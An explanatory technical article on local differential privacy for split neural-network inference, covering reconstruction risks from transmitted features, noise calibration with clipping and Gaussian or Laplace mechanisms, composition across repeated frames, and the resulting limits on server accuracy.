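# Local differential privacy for edge inference: adding noise to features before they leave the device

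## What does a device send in split inference, and what would local differential privacy promise?

Split inference runs one neural network on two machines. A phone, camera or sensor computes the network's first layers and sends the resulting numbers, called features, to a server, which computes the remaining layers and returns an answer. Because the device calculates the features from the original photograph or recording, someone who holds them may be able to reconstruct it. Local differential privacy (LDP) is a mathematical guarantee that limits how much anyone can learn about an input from the message a device sends. To obtain it, the device adds random noise to the message before sending it. Researchers also call split inference "collaborative inference", "co-inference" or "split computing", and call the features "smashed data" or "intermediate representations".

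### One image, from camera to answer

*Lightweight User-Personalization Method for Closed Split Computing* (Okada and Nishio, 2026) splits ResNet-18, a common image-classification network, between a device and a server. The network's input, x, is a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels, with three numbers per pixel for red, green and blue, or 3,072 numbers in all. The device runs the front part of the network, H, on x and sends the resulting features, z = H(x), to the server. The server runs the back part, T, on z to get T(z), a list of scores with one for each thing the picture might show, such as a cat, a truck or a ship. It then sends the highest-scoring answer back to the device.

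The device's layers slide small filters across the picture. Each filter produces a grid of numbers showing how strongly a pattern appears at each position. The first patterns are simple, such as edges. Later layers slide filters across the grids from earlier layers. At one of the points where Okada and Nishio cut the network, the features consist of 128 such grids.

The split point is the layer after which computation passes to the server. Okada and Nishio try four split points. At the earliest, the device's share of the network has about 1,730 parameters; at the latest, it has 2.78 million and needs roughly 55 million multiply-and-add steps per picture. A later split makes the features more abstract and less like the raw image, but it gives the device's small processor more work.

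He, Zhang and Lee (2019) explain in *Model Inversion Attacks Against Collaborative Inference* why a designer might split a network between a device and a server. Running the whole network on a cheap device takes too long, fills its storage and drains its battery. Sending the raw input to a server avoids these problems but uses a lot of bandwidth and reveals the input to the server. Splitting the network can be faster than either, and a designer can arrange for the features to be much smaller than the picture, which saves bandwidth. However, Okada and Nishio note that deeper splits can also produce larger features.

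Another reason to split a model is to keep it secret. Companies often deploy their models as closed programs, behind restricted interfaces or inside specialised chips, partly to protect their intellectual property. With a split, the owner can keep most of the weights (the numbers that training produced) on its own server. The same reasons for splitting apply beyond images, and *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (2026) applies split inference to language models.

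Privacy is also usually listed as an advantage, because the server receives only the features, never the picture. *Revisiting the Privacy Risks of Split Inference* (2025) says this provides "a certain level of privacy preservation", though how much is open to question.

### Who could misuse the features

He, Zhang and Lee tested this by recovering input images from the features in a split network. The survey *Model Inversion Attacks* (2024) credits them with the first systematic study of the problem. An attempt to recover the input from the features is called a reconstruction attack.

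Their attacker is the server. It follows the protocol exactly, computing the right answer from the features it receives and returning it, but its operator also tries to work out what the picture was. Security researchers call such a party "honest but curious". The user sees nothing wrong because correct answers keep arriving on time. The device is assumed to be trustworthy throughout.

The difficulty of the attack depends on what the operator knows. In the easiest case, the operator has the parameters of the device's layers, which is realistic because many model owners download a published network and deploy it. In a harder case, the operator lacks those parameters but can feed pictures it chooses through the device's layers and observe the resulting features. In the hardest case, the operator has neither the parameters nor this access, only the server's layers and some data resembling the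 training data. When the split came early, He and colleagues recovered recognisable images in all three cases, but recovery was much harder with deep splits.

The attacker could also be an eavesdropper. *Theoretical Insights in Model Inversion Robustness and Conditional Entropy Maximization* (2025) considers both an untrustworthy server and someone who intercepts the traffic, and conservatively assumes that either knows the device's layers completely. Ordinary encryption of the connection protects against the interceptor, but not against the server, which has to decrypt the features to use them, or an intruder who later breaks into the server. *How Breakable Is Privacy* (2025) also notes that encryption in transit does not prevent reconstruction once the features are exposed.

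The private information at risk depends on the sensor. He and colleagues give biosensor readings, medical examinations and faces as examples. A camera that watches an elderly person's living room for falls also captures the rest of the room, including who is visiting and what they are doing. Phone accelerometer readings contain patterns that identify a person as well as patterns that show what the person is doing. *Privacy in Deep Learning*, a survey by Mireshghallah, Taram and colleagues (2020), describes work that tries to remove the identifying patterns while still letting a service recognise the activity.

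He and colleagues suggest adding noise as a defence, either to the input before the first layer or to the features before transmission. But noise alone does not guarantee privacy. *Attacking and Protecting Data Privacy in Edge-Cloud Collaborative Inference Systems* (2021), by the same three researchers, reports that the noise-adding defences they tried failed to stop their attacks. We need a definition of sufficient protection before we can say whether a given amount of noise provides it.

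### The guarantee

Differential privacy began with databases, where a trusted curator holds many people's records and publishes statistics about them. The curator adds randomness so that any published result would be almost as probable if one person's record had been different. *What Can We Learn Privately?* (Kasiviswanathan, Lee and colleagues, 2008) contrasts this centralized model with a local one, in which people keep their data, run the randomizing procedure themselves and release only its output. The local model suits split inference because it doesn't require people to trust the party collecting the data.

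Let M stand for everything the device does between taking in an input and sending a message, noise included. M satisfies local differential privacy with parameters ε and δ if, for every pair of possible inputs x and x′ and every set S of possible messages,

Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x′) ∈ S] + δ

The probabilities come only from the device's own random draws, and the formula doesn't depend on how common various inputs are or on what the server's operator already knows. Because the inequality must hold for every pair, it also holds with x and x′ swapped. Many texts, including *Local Differential Privacy and Its Applications* (2020), give the version with δ = 0.

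The oldest example of local differential privacy is randomized response, which the statistician Stanley Warner proposed in 1965, decades before the definition, as a way to ask people embarrassing questions. In a common version with two coins, the respondent flips the first coin out of the interviewer's sight. If it lands tails, she answers truthfully. If it lands heads, she flips the second coin and says "yes" for heads and "no" for tails, whatever the truth is. She gives the true answer with probability 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4, so someone whose true answer is "yes" says "yes" with probability 3/4, and someone whose true answer is "no" says "yes" with probability 1/4. The ratio of these probabilities is 3, and the ratio for the answer "no" is also 3, so e^ε = 3 and ε = ln 3, or about 1.1. In Warner's own version, as Kasiviswanathan and colleagues describe it, people told the truth with probability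 2/3, which makes the ratio 2 and ε about 0.69.

The interviewer can still estimate the share p of the population that would truthfully say "yes". She should expect a share of 1/4 + p/2 to say "yes", so she doubles the share she observes and subtracts a half. If 40% say "yes", her estimate is 30%. With thousands of respondents, the coin flips nearly cancel out. In split inference, the server has to answer from one noisy message about one picture, so it can't average out the noise this way.

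ε can be read as a limit on how much a message can change someone's beliefs. Suppose the server's operator thinks a picture is equally likely to show an empty room or a room with a person in it. With δ = 0, the message can multiply the odds that someone is there by at most e^ε, which limits how confident the operator can become.

| ε | e^ε | Highest level a 50% suspicion can reach |
|---|---|---|
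| 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 1.65 | 62% |
| 1.1 (two coins) | 3 | 75% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 88% |
| 5 | 148 | 99.3% |
| 10 | 22,026 | 99.995% |

*Extremal Mechanisms for Local Differential Privacy* (2014) notes that the message is independent of the data at ε = 0, and that as ε goes to infinity the device may as well send the data itself. Neither extreme is useful here, since the server would be guessing at ε = 0 and the guarantee already rules out almost nothing at ε = 10. An attack at ε = 10 could still fail, because the table gives only upper limits on an attacker's success, and a real attacker may fall well short of them. Whether attackers do fall short has to be tested by experiment.

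The slack δ is mostly harmless if it is tiny, but it permits rare failures that can expose the whole input. For example, a device that sends the exact picture with probability δ and a blank message otherwise satisfies the definition with ε = 0, the strictest value. At one frame a second, or 86,400 frames a day, a camera using this scheme with δ = 0.00001 would send about one exact frame every day. Sensible mechanisms don't fail like this, but the definition alone doesn't exclude it, so a stated ε means little without its δ.

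No later computation on the message can weaken the guarantee, which matters a great deal when the adversary has a data centre's computing power. Let g be any computation on the message, and T any set of results. The result g(M(x)) falls in T exactly when M(x) falls in the set of messages that g maps into T. The inequality holds for every set of messages S, including this one, so the result satisfies the guarantee with the same ε and δ. This applies to the server's own layers and the answer they produce, to a reconstruction network trained on a million photographs, and to attacks that nobody has invented yet.

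This post-processing rule applies only if the later computation never goes back to the input. If the device sends a second noisy message computed from the same picture, the two values of ε add up. The rule also covers only the output of M. A doorbell camera that transmits only when something moves reveals that something moved, no matter how noisy the features are, unless the designer has counted the decision to transmit as part of M.

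### Which inputs the guarantee covers

Every version of differential privacy makes certain pairs of inputs, called neighbours, hard to tell apart. A value of ε has no meaning until someone defines which inputs are neighbours. Two databases are usually neighbours if they differ in one person's record. In standard LDP, any two inputs are neighbours, so any picture a camera could take has to be hard to distinguish from any other.

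*Private Federated Statistics in an Interactive Setting* (2022) distinguishes the standard form of local differential privacy, which it calls the replacement model, from a slightly weaker deletion model. Roughly, the replacement model compares any two inputs directly, while the deletion model compares each input with a fixed reference that stands for the person having supplied no data. If the output probabilities for two inputs are each within a factor of e^ε of the reference's, they can differ from each other by a factor of up to e^(2ε), so the deletion model's guarantee may be half as strong for the same ε.

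The gap is much bigger if a designer counts pictures as neighbours only when they differ in a single pixel. If a mechanism achieves ε = 1 under that definition, changing one pixel can multiply an output's probability by at most e, so the bound for changing k pixels is e^k. That is e^100 for a face that fills a 10-by-10 patch and e^1024 for two unrelated 32-by-32 pictures, while in the table above ε = 10 already permits near certainty. An abstract would report both a one-pixel guarantee and a whole-image guarantee as "ε = 1", but the first offers next to nothing to a person who wants to keep her face private, while the second is very strong.

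A guarantee for whole images may not suit every user. It covers a picture of a cat and a picture of a truck, so it limits how well the server can tell them apart, which may be exactly what the user wants the server to do. Much of the interest in smaller neighbourhoods comes from this direct conflict between privacy and accuracy.

### Protecting a query and protecting training data

When people call a model differentially private, they often mean that whoever trained it protected the training data, which is a different guarantee from the one discussed here. It limits what someone can learn about the training records by examining the finished model, such as whether a particular person's record was among them. The neighbouring inputs are two training sets that differ in one record, and the output is the model. The usual method adds noise to the parameter updates during training. Differential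 privacy in federated learning, where devices train a shared model from updates they compute on their own data, normally has the same purpose.

Suppose a hospital trains a skin-lesion classifier in this way and offers it as a service. The privacy guarantee covers the patients whose photographs it used for training, but not a new patient who submits a photograph, because the server still receives her features without added noise. Adding noise to her features would protect her but not the patients in the training set, so the service needs both protections to cover both groups.

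In split inference, the server has the features as well as the model's parameters, and the features depend on the input more than on anything else. He et al. thought that inputs to a trained model should, if anything, be harder to recover than training data, partly because the parameters do not depend on a new input and so cannot reveal it. This is right about the parameters, but the reasoning does not extend to the features.

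Mireshghallah and colleagues surveyed the field in 2020 and found very few systems that used differential privacy for queries, although it was common in training. They attributed this to its worst-case guarantee, which requires intense noise on every part of the input and so reduces the accuracy of a network trained on clean data. In training, each record is one of many and has little influence on the model even before noise is added, whereas a query is sent alone, so all the noise has to be added to that one message.

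## How much noise must the device add?

The noise has to hide the difference between the features of any two inputs, so its size depends on how large that difference can be. For each input, the device computes the features, clips them (shrinks them if they are too large), adds random noise and sends the result. *Adversary-Aware Private Inference over Wireless Channels* (Seif, Egan and colleagues, 2025) describes this procedure for sensors that send features by radio, with a compression step between clipping and adding noise. The designer chooses the clipping bound and the noise level in advance. The device then needs one random number per feature, from a generator that the server can't predict.

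### How far apart two sets of features can be

A norm measures the size of a list of numbers. The L1 norm is the sum of their absolute values. The L2 norm is the ordinary length, the square root of the sum of their squares. The maximum norm is the largest absolute value. For the list (3, −4), these norms are 7, 5 and 4.

The sensitivity, Δ, is the largest norm of H(x) − H(x′) over all pairs of neighbouring inputs x and x′. In *Beyond Laplace and Gaussian*, Rinberg, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) define it for a family of norms and point out that changing the norm doesn't change which inputs are neighbours. In standard LDP all inputs are neighbours, so the sensitivity is the greatest distance between any two feature lists the device could produce. The choice of norm matters a lot when there are many features. If 1,024 features can each change by 1 at once, the sensitivity is 1 in the maximum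 norm, 32 in L2 and 1,024 in L1.

The designer needs an upper bound on the deep network's sensitivity that holds for every possible input. Testing can't provide one. She could run a million pictures through the device's layers and record the largest gap between their features, but an untested picture might produce a larger gap, which would make the guarantee false. One such bound is the network's Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which it can stretch the distance between two inputs, multiplied by the greatest possible distance between inputs. For 32-by-32 colour pictures whose 3,072 numbers all lie between 0 and 1, the greatest L2 distance is √3072, or about 55.

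The Lipschitz constant is hard to compute. Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, proved that finding it exactly is NP-hard even for a network with two layers, so no efficient method works for all such networks unless P = NP. Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana (2026), in *Convex Networks Remain Hard to Certify*, showed that the problem stays hard for a very simple class of convex networks with one hidden layer. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) covers the L1 and maximum norms as well as L2, and notes that with three layers even approximating the constant to within any fixed factor is NP-hard. According to *APX-Hardness of Computing Lipschitz Constants for Multi-Parametric Quadratic Programs* (2026), even when the input is a single number, no efficient algorithm can guarantee an answer within about 5% for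 deep enough networks unless P = NP.

These are worst-case results, and a particular network may be easier. *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reports bounds that almost match the true constant for networks trained on MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits. A quick method is to multiply together the largest stretch of each layer, but the result can be far too high, because the direction one layer stretches most is rarely the direction the next layer stretches most. Scaman and Virmaux tried it on a ten-layer image network trained on MNIST and got a bound of 4.5 million. Their own refined method lowered this to 820,000, while the largest stretch they could find by searching was about 108. They suspected that the search had missed the maximum, so the true value is somewhere between those two figures. For a ten-layer network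 with only two input numbers, where a grid search should come close to the true value, they found a stretch of 17 against a bound of 19,248. Since the noise grows in proportion to the sensitivity, a designer who relied on that bound would add roughly a thousand times too much.

### Clipping

Clipping avoids the whole problem by forcing the features into a region of known size. The designer picks a bound C, and the device replaces its features z with

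z · min(1, C / ‖z‖₂)

where ‖z‖₂ is the L2 norm of z. A list longer than C shrinks to length C and keeps its direction, and a shorter list stays as it is. All clipped lists then lie within a ball of radius C. Two of them can sit at opposite ends of the ball, so the L2 sensitivity is 2C, whatever the network does and however strange the input. Seif and colleagues accordingly define neighbouring features as any two that are up to 2C apart.

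The L2 sensitivity is 2C when comparing two arbitrary inputs. A value of C is right for comparing each input with a fixed reference whose features are all zero, as in the deletion model described earlier, but it is too small here. The device can use a smaller value than 2C if it clips straight after a ReLU, an operation in many networks that replaces negative numbers with zero. No two feature lists can then point in opposite directions, and the L2 sensitivity falls to √2 · C.

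Halving the bound C halves the noise, but it also halves the length of every list that reaches the bound, so the signal-to-noise ratio for those lists stays the same. Setting C far above the features' usual length adds unnecessary noise, because the device must then cover differences that almost never occur.

The order of clipping and compression also affects how much noise the device must add. Seif and colleagues clip the features first and then compress them by multiplying them by a random matrix, which can stretch them again. Their sensitivity bound is therefore 2C times a bound on how much the matrix can stretch any vector. That second bound can fail with probability δ, which raises the slack in their privacy guarantee to 2δ. Clipping after compression would make the sensitivity 2C for any matrix.

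### Laplace and Gaussian noise

Laplace noise has a sharp peak at zero and a probability density proportional to e^(−|t|/b), where b is its scale. The device draws a separate value for each feature, with

b = Δ₁ / ε

where Δ₁ is the L1 sensitivity. To see why this works, take one message and two inputs that could have produced it. If a feature differs by s between the two inputs, the density of the noise needed to produce that part of the message differs by a factor of at most e^(s/b). The factors for all the features multiply, so their exponents add up to at most Δ₁/b, which is ε. The guarantee holds for every message, with δ = 0.

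Gaussian noise follows the bell curve. The classical rule sets its standard deviation, again separately for each feature, to

σ = Δ₂ · √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε

where Δ₂ is the L2 sensitivity. Gaussian noise looks the same in every direction, so only the noise along the straight line between two feature lists affects how well anyone can tell them apart. That is why the rule uses the L2 distance. The tails of the bell curve fall so steeply that a very unusual message can be far more probable under one input than under another, and no finite ε covers every message. The slack δ covers these rare cases.

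Suppose a device clips its feature vector to an L2 norm of 1, so the sensitivity is 2, and the designer wants ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001. The Gaussian mechanism then adds independent noise to each feature with standard deviation σ = 2√(2 ln(1.25/δ))/ε, or about 9.7. Across d features, the noise has a typical length of σ√d, which is about 310 for 1,024 features and about 78 for 64. The clipped feature vector has a length of at most 1 in both cases.

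The standard proof of the classical rule covers ε only up to 1. Balle and Wang (2018), in *Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy*, proved that the rule can't hold for all larger values. For large ε, the noise must be at least Δ₂/√(2ε), which shrinks more slowly than the 1/ε in the classical rule, so the rule eventually gives too little noise. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Reviewing and Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy*, calculated that with δ = 0.00001, the classical rule fails for every ε above 8.43. They list twelve papers from 2014 to 2018 that used a classical rule where it fails. The error is often small. At ε = 10 and the same δ, the rule gives about 3% too little noise, and the true ε is about 10.4.

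Below that point the classical rule adds more noise than it has to. Balle and Wang found the exact condition, which they call the analytic Gaussian mechanism. Gaussian noise satisfies the guarantee if and only if

Φ(Δ₂/2σ − εσ/Δ₂) − e^ε · Φ(−Δ₂/2σ − εσ/Δ₂) ≤ δ

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below t. No simple formula gives σ, but a computer can find the smallest value that works by repeatedly halving an interval. In the example it is about 7.5 instead of 9.7. Zhao and colleagues offer closed formulas that work for any ε and need slightly more noise than the exact solution, and suggest them for devices with little computing power. A designer with a fixed ε needs to solve the condition only once, however, and can do so on a laptop before the device ships.

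The exact condition gives the following noise for the same clipping bound and δ:

| ε | σ | Noise length, 64 features | Noise length, 1,024 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.5 | 60 | 239 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 32 | 128 |
| 5 | 1.8 | 14 | 57 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 8 | 32 |

The feature vector has a length of at most 1. Even at ε = 10, where the guarantee is weak enough that someone could become almost certain about the input, the noise added to 1,024 features is 32 times as long as the feature vector.

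### What more features cost

These lengths can make the situation look worse than it is when the server's task is simple. Suppose the server must decide between two known, equally likely feature lists at opposite ends of the ball. It can ignore the noise in every direction except the line between them, so the number of features makes no difference. It would guess right 54% of the time with σ = 9.7 and 84% with σ = 1. A server that sorts pictures into many classes has to use more directions, each with its own noise. Seif and colleagues find that, when the privacy requirement is strict, the squared error in the recovered features grows in proportion to the number of features.

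Real feature lists can be much longer than 1,024. Okada and Nishio's network has a split point with 128 grids. If each grid were 16 by 16, the device would send 32,768 features, and with σ = 9.7, as in the ε = 1 example, the noise would have a length of about 1,750. A designer can shorten the list by pooling or compressing the features before clipping, which reduces both the total noise and the amount of data to send.

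Because the server knows the distribution of the noise, it can try to remove some of it from the message without weakening the privacy guarantee. Balle and Wang recommend this, and in their tests on taxi pick-ups and drop-offs in Manhattan it made the underlying pattern visible again. It would not recover useful features in the example above. If the features behave like 1,024 small random numbers that form a vector of length about 1, the best estimate multiplies each received number by roughly 0.00001. This reduces the expected squared error from about 96,000 to about 1, but the server would do about as well by ignoring the message and guessing all zeros.

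Some designers clip each feature separately to the range from −B to B. Each feature can then change by up to 2B, and a different picture can change all d features at once, so the L1 sensitivity is 2Bd and the L2 sensitivity is 2B√d. It is easy to use 2B by mistake, but that is the sensitivity only in the maximum norm, which neither noise rule uses. If a device with 1,024 features adds Laplace noise of scale 2B/ε to each one, each feature on its own has the promised ε, but the whole message has an ε 1,024 times as large. At a nominal ε of 1, the bound on the probability ratio is therefore e^1024 instead of e. Several published systems have trouble with this, as a later section shows.

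With the correct L1 sensitivity, Laplace noise is much larger than the features themselves. For B = 1, d = 1,024 and ε = 1, its scale is 2,048 and its standard deviation is about 2,900, while the features never exceed 1. The classical Gaussian rule gives a standard deviation of 310 for the same clipping, but requires a small nonzero δ. The gap widens as features are added, because Laplace noise per feature grows with d and Gaussian noise grows with √d.

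Laplace noise can still be the better choice when very few features are non-zero. A device could clip the L1 norm to 1, which makes the L1 sensitivity 2 regardless of the number of features. At ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, Laplace noise would then be smaller relative to the signal than the best Gaussian noise if about seven or fewer of the 1,024 features were non-zero and those were equal in size. Features from an image network are rarely that sparse.

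Other shapes of noise don't seem to improve on Gaussian noise. Rinberg and colleagues studied a family of noise distributions that includes both Laplace and Gaussian, with a parameter that varies the shape continuously. They tested it in two methods for training private models, and Gaussian noise did as well as or better than every alternative they could feasibly compute. Neither method was split inference, but both add noise to long lists of numbers, as split inference does, so the result gives some support for using Gaussian noise by default.

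### Sending more than once

Everything so far concerns a single message. When a device sends several messages about the same input, with fresh noise each time, their ε values add up, and so do their δ values. This composition rule never underestimates the privacy loss, but Rinberg and colleagues warn that it greatly overestimates the loss when there are many messages.

For Gaussian noise there is an exact alternative. Zhao and colleagues show that several noisy releases, with sensitivities Δᵢ and noise levels σᵢ, are together equivalent to one release with sensitivity 1 and noise

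σ* = (Σ Δᵢ²/σᵢ²)^(−1/2)

When all k releases have the same sensitivity and noise, they give the same privacy as one message with the noise divided by √k. The server can get this less noisy message by averaging. Suppose a camera watches an unchanging scene and sends 100 copies of its features with σ = 9.7. Averaging them leaves the features unchanged but reduces the noise's standard deviation to 0.97. For 1,024 features, the length of the noise vector drops from 310 to 31. Adding up the privacy parameters of the 100 messages gives an ε of 100 and a δ of 0.001. The Gaussian calculation gives an ε of about 10.4 with δ still at 0.00001, which is a far better guarantee but still a weak one.

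If a camera sends one frame a second and nothing moves all day, averaging the frames divides the noise by 294. This reduces the noise's length to about 1, the maximum length of a feature list. At 30 frames a second, the same reduction takes about an hour. So a budget of ε = 1 per frame could expose the layout of a room by the end of the day.

The per-frame guarantee holds for two videos that differ in a single frame. But someone who sits in the room for an hour appears in 3,600 frames at one frame a second. To hide whether she was there, the device has to make two videos that differ in all 3,600 frames hard to tell apart, and for that comparison the Gaussian calculation gives an ε of about 130. If she moves, the server can't simply average the frames, but the guarantee must also hold when she sits still.

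The designer could instead set one budget for the whole day. Spreading ε = 1 over 86,400 frames requires a σ of about 2,200 in each frame, which is enough noise to obscure any single frame. Sending fewer frames reduces the noise, but only in proportion to the square root of the number of frames, so a camera that sends one frame a minute instead of one a second needs about an eighth as much.

The device can also resend the same noisy message while the scene stays the same. Repeating a message reveals nothing more about the picture, and averaging identical copies doesn't remove any noise. But the device must draw new noise as soon as the features change. If it reused the old noise, the server could subtract one message from the other and get the exact change in the clipped features. Switching messages also shows the server when something in the room changed, the same leak as with the doorbell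 camera.

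## How accurate can the server's answer be at a given ε?

Noise that hides the whole picture also hides some of the information the server needs to tell a cat from a truck. This puts an upper limit on the server's accuracy that depends only on ε, δ and the number of possible answers.

### The ceiling

Suppose the server must choose among k equally likely classes. Take one picture from each class, x₁ to x_k, and write P(i | j) for the probability that the server answers i when the device holds x_j. By the post-processing rule, the server's answer satisfies the same guarantee as the message. With δ = 0, every pair of pictures therefore obeys

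P(i | i) ≤ e^ε · P(i | j)

If the server answers "cat" to a cat with some probability, it must answer "cat" to a truck with at least 1/e^ε of that probability. For any one picture x_j, the probabilities of all k answers add up to 1, so

P(j | j) + e^(−ε) · Σ P(i | i) ≤ 1

where the sum runs over every class i except j. Now add up these k inequalities, one for each picture. Each P(i | i) appears once on its own and k − 1 times multiplied by e^(−ε). If a is the average of the P(i | i), which is the server's mean accuracy, then a · (1 + (k − 1)e^(−ε)) ≤ 1, or

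a ≤ e^ε / (e^ε + k − 1)

The derivation also holds for real classes, which contain many pictures, because each step still works after averaging over the pictures in each class. It doesn't depend on the network, its training or the server's computing power, so a better model can't raise the limit.

| Classes | ε = 1 | ε = 5 | ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 73% | 99.3% | nearly 100% |
| 10 | 23% | 94% | 99.96% |
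| 1,000 | 0.3% | 13% | 96% |

Allowing a nonzero δ hardly helps. The first inequality gains "+ δ" on its right-hand side, and the same steps give

a ≤ (e^ε + (k − 1)δ) / (e^ε + k − 1)

This exceeds the earlier limit by less than δ, which is under a thousandth of a percentage point when δ = 0.00001.

*Bayes Security* (Chatzikokolakis, Cherubin and colleagues, 2020) restates a theorem by Alvim and colleagues that limits how much a differentially private output can help an attacker guess a secret. For a single record with equally likely values, this limit reduces to the ceiling above. A server classifying a picture and an attacker guessing its class face the same problem, so any limit on the attacker's accuracy also applies to the server.

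A device can reach the ceiling with randomized response over k possible answers, which Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath describe in *Extremal Mechanisms for Local Differential Privacy*. The device works out the correct class, sends it with probability e^ε/(e^ε + k − 1), and otherwise sends one of the other classes at random. But to do this the device must run the whole classifier itself, so it doesn't need the server.

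### Why noisy features do much worse

In split inference the device adds noise before anyone has worked out the answer, and this costs far more accuracy than the ceiling requires. The previous section's example of a server choosing between two known feature lists extends to more classes. Suppose that all pictures in a class produce exactly the same features, that the lists for different classes lie as far apart as clipping allows, and that the device adds the smallest Gaussian noise that satisfies the guarantee at δ = 0.00001. If the server picks the list nearest to the message, its accuracy would be:

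| Classes | ε = 1 | ε = 5 | ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55% | 71% | 84% |
| 10 | 12% | 22% | 36% |
| 1,000 | 0.2% | 0.5% | 1.7% |

With ten classes and ε = 10, the highest possible accuracy is 99.96%, but the server reaches 36%. For 90% accuracy, randomized response needs an ε of 4.4, while Gaussian noise on these idealised features needs about 40.

Accuracy would be even lower with real features, because pictures of the same class differ. Features also carry information about lighting and background, which takes up part of the clipped length without helping the answer. *InfoDecom* (2025) argues that such redundant information worsens the trade-off between privacy and accuracy, and removes it before adding noise. *Can Differential Privacy Practically Protect Collaborative Deep Learning Inference* (2021) warns that adding noise on the device alone makes the service inaccurate, and tests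 a scheme that also trains the server's layers to handle the noise. Such training can recover some accuracy but can't raise it above the ceiling.

Additive noise also wastes accuracy on much smaller problems. Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath measured how well an analyst could tell two distributions apart under different mechanisms, using 100 random pairs of distributions over only six possible values. Randomized response was best at large ε, while at small ε it was best to send a single randomized bit indicating which distribution was more likely. Both did much better than geometric noise, the whole-number counterpart of Laplace noise.

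They also proved that, for a broad class of usefulness measures, at least one optimal mechanism is what they call a staircase mechanism. In a staircase mechanism, the probabilities of any given message under two different inputs are either equal or differ by a factor of exactly e^ε. *Factorization by extremal privacy mechanisms* (2025) shows that any mechanism with δ = 0 can be broken into two steps, one of which is a staircase mechanism. Finding the best staircase mechanism for k possible inputs means solving a linear program with 2^k variables, which is feasible for six inputs but not when the input could be any picture a camera can take.

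### Hiding everything except the answer

The limit on accuracy comes from comparing inputs that have different correct answers. A designer might therefore settle for a weaker privacy guarantee, in which the server can tell cats from trucks but can't tell one cat from another. Carlini, Deng and colleagues (2020) proved in *Is Private Learning Possible with Instance Encoding?* that this is also hard to achieve.

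In instance encoding, a data owner transforms each training example, possibly at random, and releases the transformed examples for others to train on. A paper on this method is about training, but its definition of accuracy on encoded instances fits split inference well. It defines this accuracy as how often a model gives the correct label for the original input when it sees only the encoded version. The server's layers have the same task when they receive noisy features.

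The privacy test is a game in which the attacker chooses two inputs with the same label, receives an encoding of one, and guesses which it was. This is a weaker requirement than LDP, which also covers pairs with different labels.

One theorem applies when the same encodings can answer many unrelated yes-or-no questions, such as whether a picture shows a person, was taken indoors or was taken at night. To decide which of two candidate pictures was encoded, the attacker trains a classifier for each question and runs them all on the encoding. The attacker picks the first candidate if most of the answers match it, and the second otherwise. The classifiers are usually right about the encoded picture, while an unrelated picture would differ on about half of the questions.

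The theorem measures the attacker's success by a gap: how much more often the attacker names an input when it is the right one than when it is the wrong one. This gap is at least

0.99 − r/γ

where r is the classifiers' error rate on encodings, and γ is a share of the questions such that a random picture's answers differ from any fixed list of answers on at least that share, with probability 99%. If r is 5% and γ is 0.4, the gap is at least 0.865, so the attacker guesses correctly about 93% of the time. By the two-class ceiling, an encoder this useful can't have an ε below about 2.6. Even with perfect classifiers, the theorem's gap never exceeds 0.99, which corresponds to an ε of about 5.3. It therefore can't rule out any guarantee weaker than that.

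A second theorem covers an encoder built for a single yes-or-no question. Suppose the device can encode the same picture many times with fresh randomness, and the server takes a majority vote over its answers. If those answers are right more often than wrong on nearly every picture, the vote is almost always right. Otherwise, some pictures give unreliable answers while others with the same label give reliable ones, and an attacker can use this difference to tell them apart. An encoding that makes all pictures in a class look alike must therefore contain nearly all the information a perfect classifier would provide. With a 10% error rate on single encodings, either the attacker can guess correctly about 67% of the time or someone can efficiently build a classifier with at most 5% error.

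Carlini and colleagues point out that an encoder can avoid this conflict by sending only the correct label, which is perfectly accurate and reveals nothing that distinguishes two inputs with the same label. But as with randomized response, the device has then already computed the label that the server was supposed to compute.

The theorems also do not rule out an encoding that prevents reconstruction, since an attacker may be able to tell two images apart without being able to reconstruct either. The paper's practical attack did reconstruct images, but it targeted one scheme, InstaHide, which blends several images and randomly flips the signs of the pixel values. From 5,000 encoded images, the attack recovered nearly identical copies of all 100 private originals. InstaHide had no differential privacy guarantee, so this result is evidence against informal privacy arguments, not against calibrated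 noise.

In *Spectrum-Aware Bounds on Invertibility for Privacy-Enhancing Instance Encoding*, Hwang, Li and Maeng (2026) conclude from these results that any meaningfully strong differential privacy guarantee is incompatible with useful instance encoding, and that designers should aim for a weaker goal, such as preventing near-exact reconstruction. The accuracy ceiling supports this conclusion for tasks with many classes, if "meaningfully strong" means an ε of around 1. The conclusion doesn't hold for every task, because the ceiling is higher when a question has only two possible answers.

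### When a useful answer is still possible

With two equally likely classes, the accuracy ceiling is 95% at ε = 3. Whether that is enough depends on how the service uses the answers. A fall detector that reached this ceiling, with the same error rate on falls and ordinary frames, would raise a false alarm on 4.7% of ordinary frames, or about 170 times an hour at one frame a second. Combining frames would reduce the false alarms, but each additional frame uses more of the privacy budget.

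Rare events are harder to detect. If 90% of frames show an empty room, the odds are 9 to 1 against someone being there. At ε = 2, a message can change those odds by a factor of at most 7.4, so "empty" is always the more likely answer. The server is then most accurate if it ignores the message and always answers "empty", which makes it right 90% of the time but means it never detects anyone.

These figures apply when the original picture determines the correct answer, but many tasks are ambiguous even without noise. For two equally common classes, Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath's results imply that LDP shrinks the best possible classifier's margin over 50% by a factor of at least (e^ε + 1)/(e^ε − 1). At ε = 1 this factor is about 2.2, so if the best classifier would get 95% accuracy from the original pictures, the limit under LDP is about 71%.

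A designer can also avoid the ceiling by narrowing the definition of neighbouring inputs. The derivation works only if a cat and a truck are neighbours. If the guarantee covers only pairs of pictures that differ in one person's face, for example, it no longer directly limits how well the server can tell cats from trucks. If a chain of m steps between neighbours connects the two pictures, a weaker limit still applies, with mε replacing ε in the formula. The extra accuracy comes from weakening the privacy guarantee, as with the single-pixel guarantee described earlier. Hwang and colleagues also object that many schemes that scale privacy with distance use distances that have no clear meaning to a person.

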